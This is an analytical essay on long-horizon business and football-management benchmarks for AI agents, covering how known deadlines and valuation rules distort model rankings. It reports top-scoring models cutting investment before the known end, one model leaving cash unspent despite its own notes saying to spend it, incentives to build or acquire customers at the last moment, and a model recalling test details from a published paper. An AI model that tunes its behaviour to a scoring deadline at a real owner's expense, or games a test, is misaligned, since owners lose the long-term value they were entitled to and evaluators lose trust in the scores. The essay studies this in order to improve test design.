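Claude Fable 5 had the highest average over three simulated worlds, 90.9 points. The best of six people playing for the first time scored 74.6, and a simple rule-based manager averaged 17.1. A manager that never acted averaged −0.9, below all 15 models, so Astra's strategy in MMM-Bench would have failed here.

For one of the three worlds, Wang and colleagues list each model's score after every fifth season. The table gives the ranks of five of the 15 models.

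| Model | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 | 1 | 8 | 12 |

The ranking after five years had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the final ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. By year 15 the correlation was 0.78.

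Wang and colleagues conclude that a shorter test would have ranked different models at the top. This is probably true, but a five-year test is not the same as the first five years of a 20-year one. Grok 4.5 might have invested less in its early seasons if it had been told the run would end in year 5.

In a separate competition, the models managed rival clubs in the same league. Gemini 3 Flash led the table after five years, but its club already had a negative net worth. It scored 12.7 points at that stage, compared with 47.4 for Fable 5 in second place, and finished 13th of 16. A test that counted only league position and stopped after five years would have ranked it first.

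Claude Opus 4.8's results suggest how much the choice of score matters. It finished third of 16 in CEO-Bench after building up cash early and then becoming passive, but 12th of 15 in FM-Bench, where it also held a lot of cash. The two games differ in many ways, but holding cash is safer in CEO-Bench, where the score is closing cash, than in FM-Bench, where most spare cash counts at 30 per cent. During the shared league, Opus 4.8 wrote in its notes that it should spend its reserves on better players, but it still ended with about 2,100 million credits unspent.

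### Cutting investment before the end

Wang and colleagues compared how often each model invested in facilities or promoted academy players in years 2 to 16 and in years 17 to 20. Models that cut back more in the later years tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.58 between the change in these actions and the score. Fable 5 dropped from 2.4 actions a season to 0.8. Gemini 3.5 Flash increased from 2.4 to 3.3, was still building facilities in year 19, and finished 13th.

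The evidence for this link is moderate. With 15 models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But Wang and colleagues tried at least nine measures of behaviour, which makes one such chance result more likely. Within each of the three worlds, the correlation was only about −0.3. Better models may also cut back at the end and score well for separate reasons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that cutting back caused the higher scores.

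If the link is real, it could mean that the better models plan well or that they have fitted their behaviour to the deadline, which amount to the same thing within the game. An academy player who needs six years to develop is of little use to a manager whose final score is taken after three. The delivery robot made the same kind of adjustment when, with 15 steps left, it finished with a printer round instead of starting a second mail round.

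The difference matters when someone uses the score to choose a manager for a real club, which will continue after the test period. The next manager would inherit an academy that had been underfunded for four years. FM-Bench's net worth term includes existing players and buildings, but it doesn't fully count what a good academy would produce in years 21 to 30.

An evaluator could help separate planning from a fixed habit by running the same models for 20 years and for 30, then comparing their investment in years 17 to 20. A model that cuts back only in the 20-year run is responding to the deadline, which suggests it would keep investing if the owner wanted the club to last. A model that cuts back in both runs would probably neglect a real club's future too.

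A rich club can gain a little under this score by building until the last day. Suppose it has more cash than the score counts in full and spends 10 million of the excess on a new stand. That money counted as 3 million when it was cash, but the unfinished stand counts as 5 million if its book value equals its cost.

### Changing the deadline

The simplest remedy is a longer run. In the software company, a project that needs 140 days to break even is unattractive for the last 28 per cent of a 500-day run, but only for the last 2.8 per cent of a 5,000-day run. A longer run still has a deadline, though, and it costs more. One 500-day run cost $265 with Fable 5 and $348 with Opus 4.8. Tests on real businesses can't be sped up, so by the end of a one-year test, newer models would already have replaced the ones tested.

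Valuing assets at the end lets the evaluator stop early without treating every unfinished investment as a loss. The difficulty is choosing the prices. Suppose a software company has 1,000 subscribers who each bring in $50 of profit a month. If 5 per cent cancel each month, a subscriber's expected future profit is

50 + 50 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.95² + … = 50/0.05 = $1,000

and the customer base is worth $1 million. If 20 per cent cancel each month, it is worth only $250,000. An evaluator who credits the agent with $1,000 per subscriber also gives it a reason to spend $500 on attracting each new subscriber in the final week, even if most of them will leave within a month.

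The first version of Vending-Bench had this fault when it counted unsold drinks at their wholesale price. FM-Bench's reduced prices are a sensible precaution, but its designers chose the percentages by testing them on simple programs, and other percentages would give different incentives. A buyer's offer would provide a price for a real business, but few people would bid for a three-day-old website.

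If the run ends at random, the agent has no known last day to prepare for. Suppose the software company has a 0.2 per cent chance of stopping each day, so that the run lasts 500 days on average. The $100,000 research project then has an expected return of about $461,000 whether the agent starts it on day 1 or day 400, so the agent never has a reason to stop investing in such projects.

A random end makes the results noisy. About one run in ten would stop within 53 days, and one in ten would last more than 1,150. The evaluator would need many runs, and should give every agent the same stopping dates so that none gets more time by luck. Drawing the date from a narrower range, such as days 400 to 600, makes the runs more alike in length but partly brings back the deadline, because an agent that reaches day 590 knows it has at most ten days left.

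The evaluator could also fix the date and keep it secret. The test would then partly measure how well agents guess the date. The date may also not stay secret, since Fable 5.2 remembered details of Vending-Bench from the published paper.

A discount doesn't solve the problem if the agent knows the last day. With a γ of 0.998 per day, the research project started on day 400 returns about $52,000 instead of $60,000 on its outlay of $100,000, so the agent has even less reason to start it. If the run ends at random with the same γ, the agent has more reason to start the project because it might continue past day 500. Discounting helps only if the run has no fixed end, or if the evaluator also values what comes after it.

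With a γ of 0.9 per year, a title in the last football season would count only 14 per cent as much as one in the first, which would favour models that start well and then decline. A real interest rate would avoid most of this distortion but would barely affect a short test. At 5 per cent a year, it changes the value of money over 77 hours by about 0.04 per cent.

For simulations, stopping all the agents on the same hidden date and valuing what they leave behind cautiously seems better than any single remedy. Publishing the results at several dates, as Wang and colleagues do, would still help readers see whether the ranking depends on the date chosen. For the 15 real businesses, the most informative addition would be another three months of accounts, which would show whether any builders ordered a second report.
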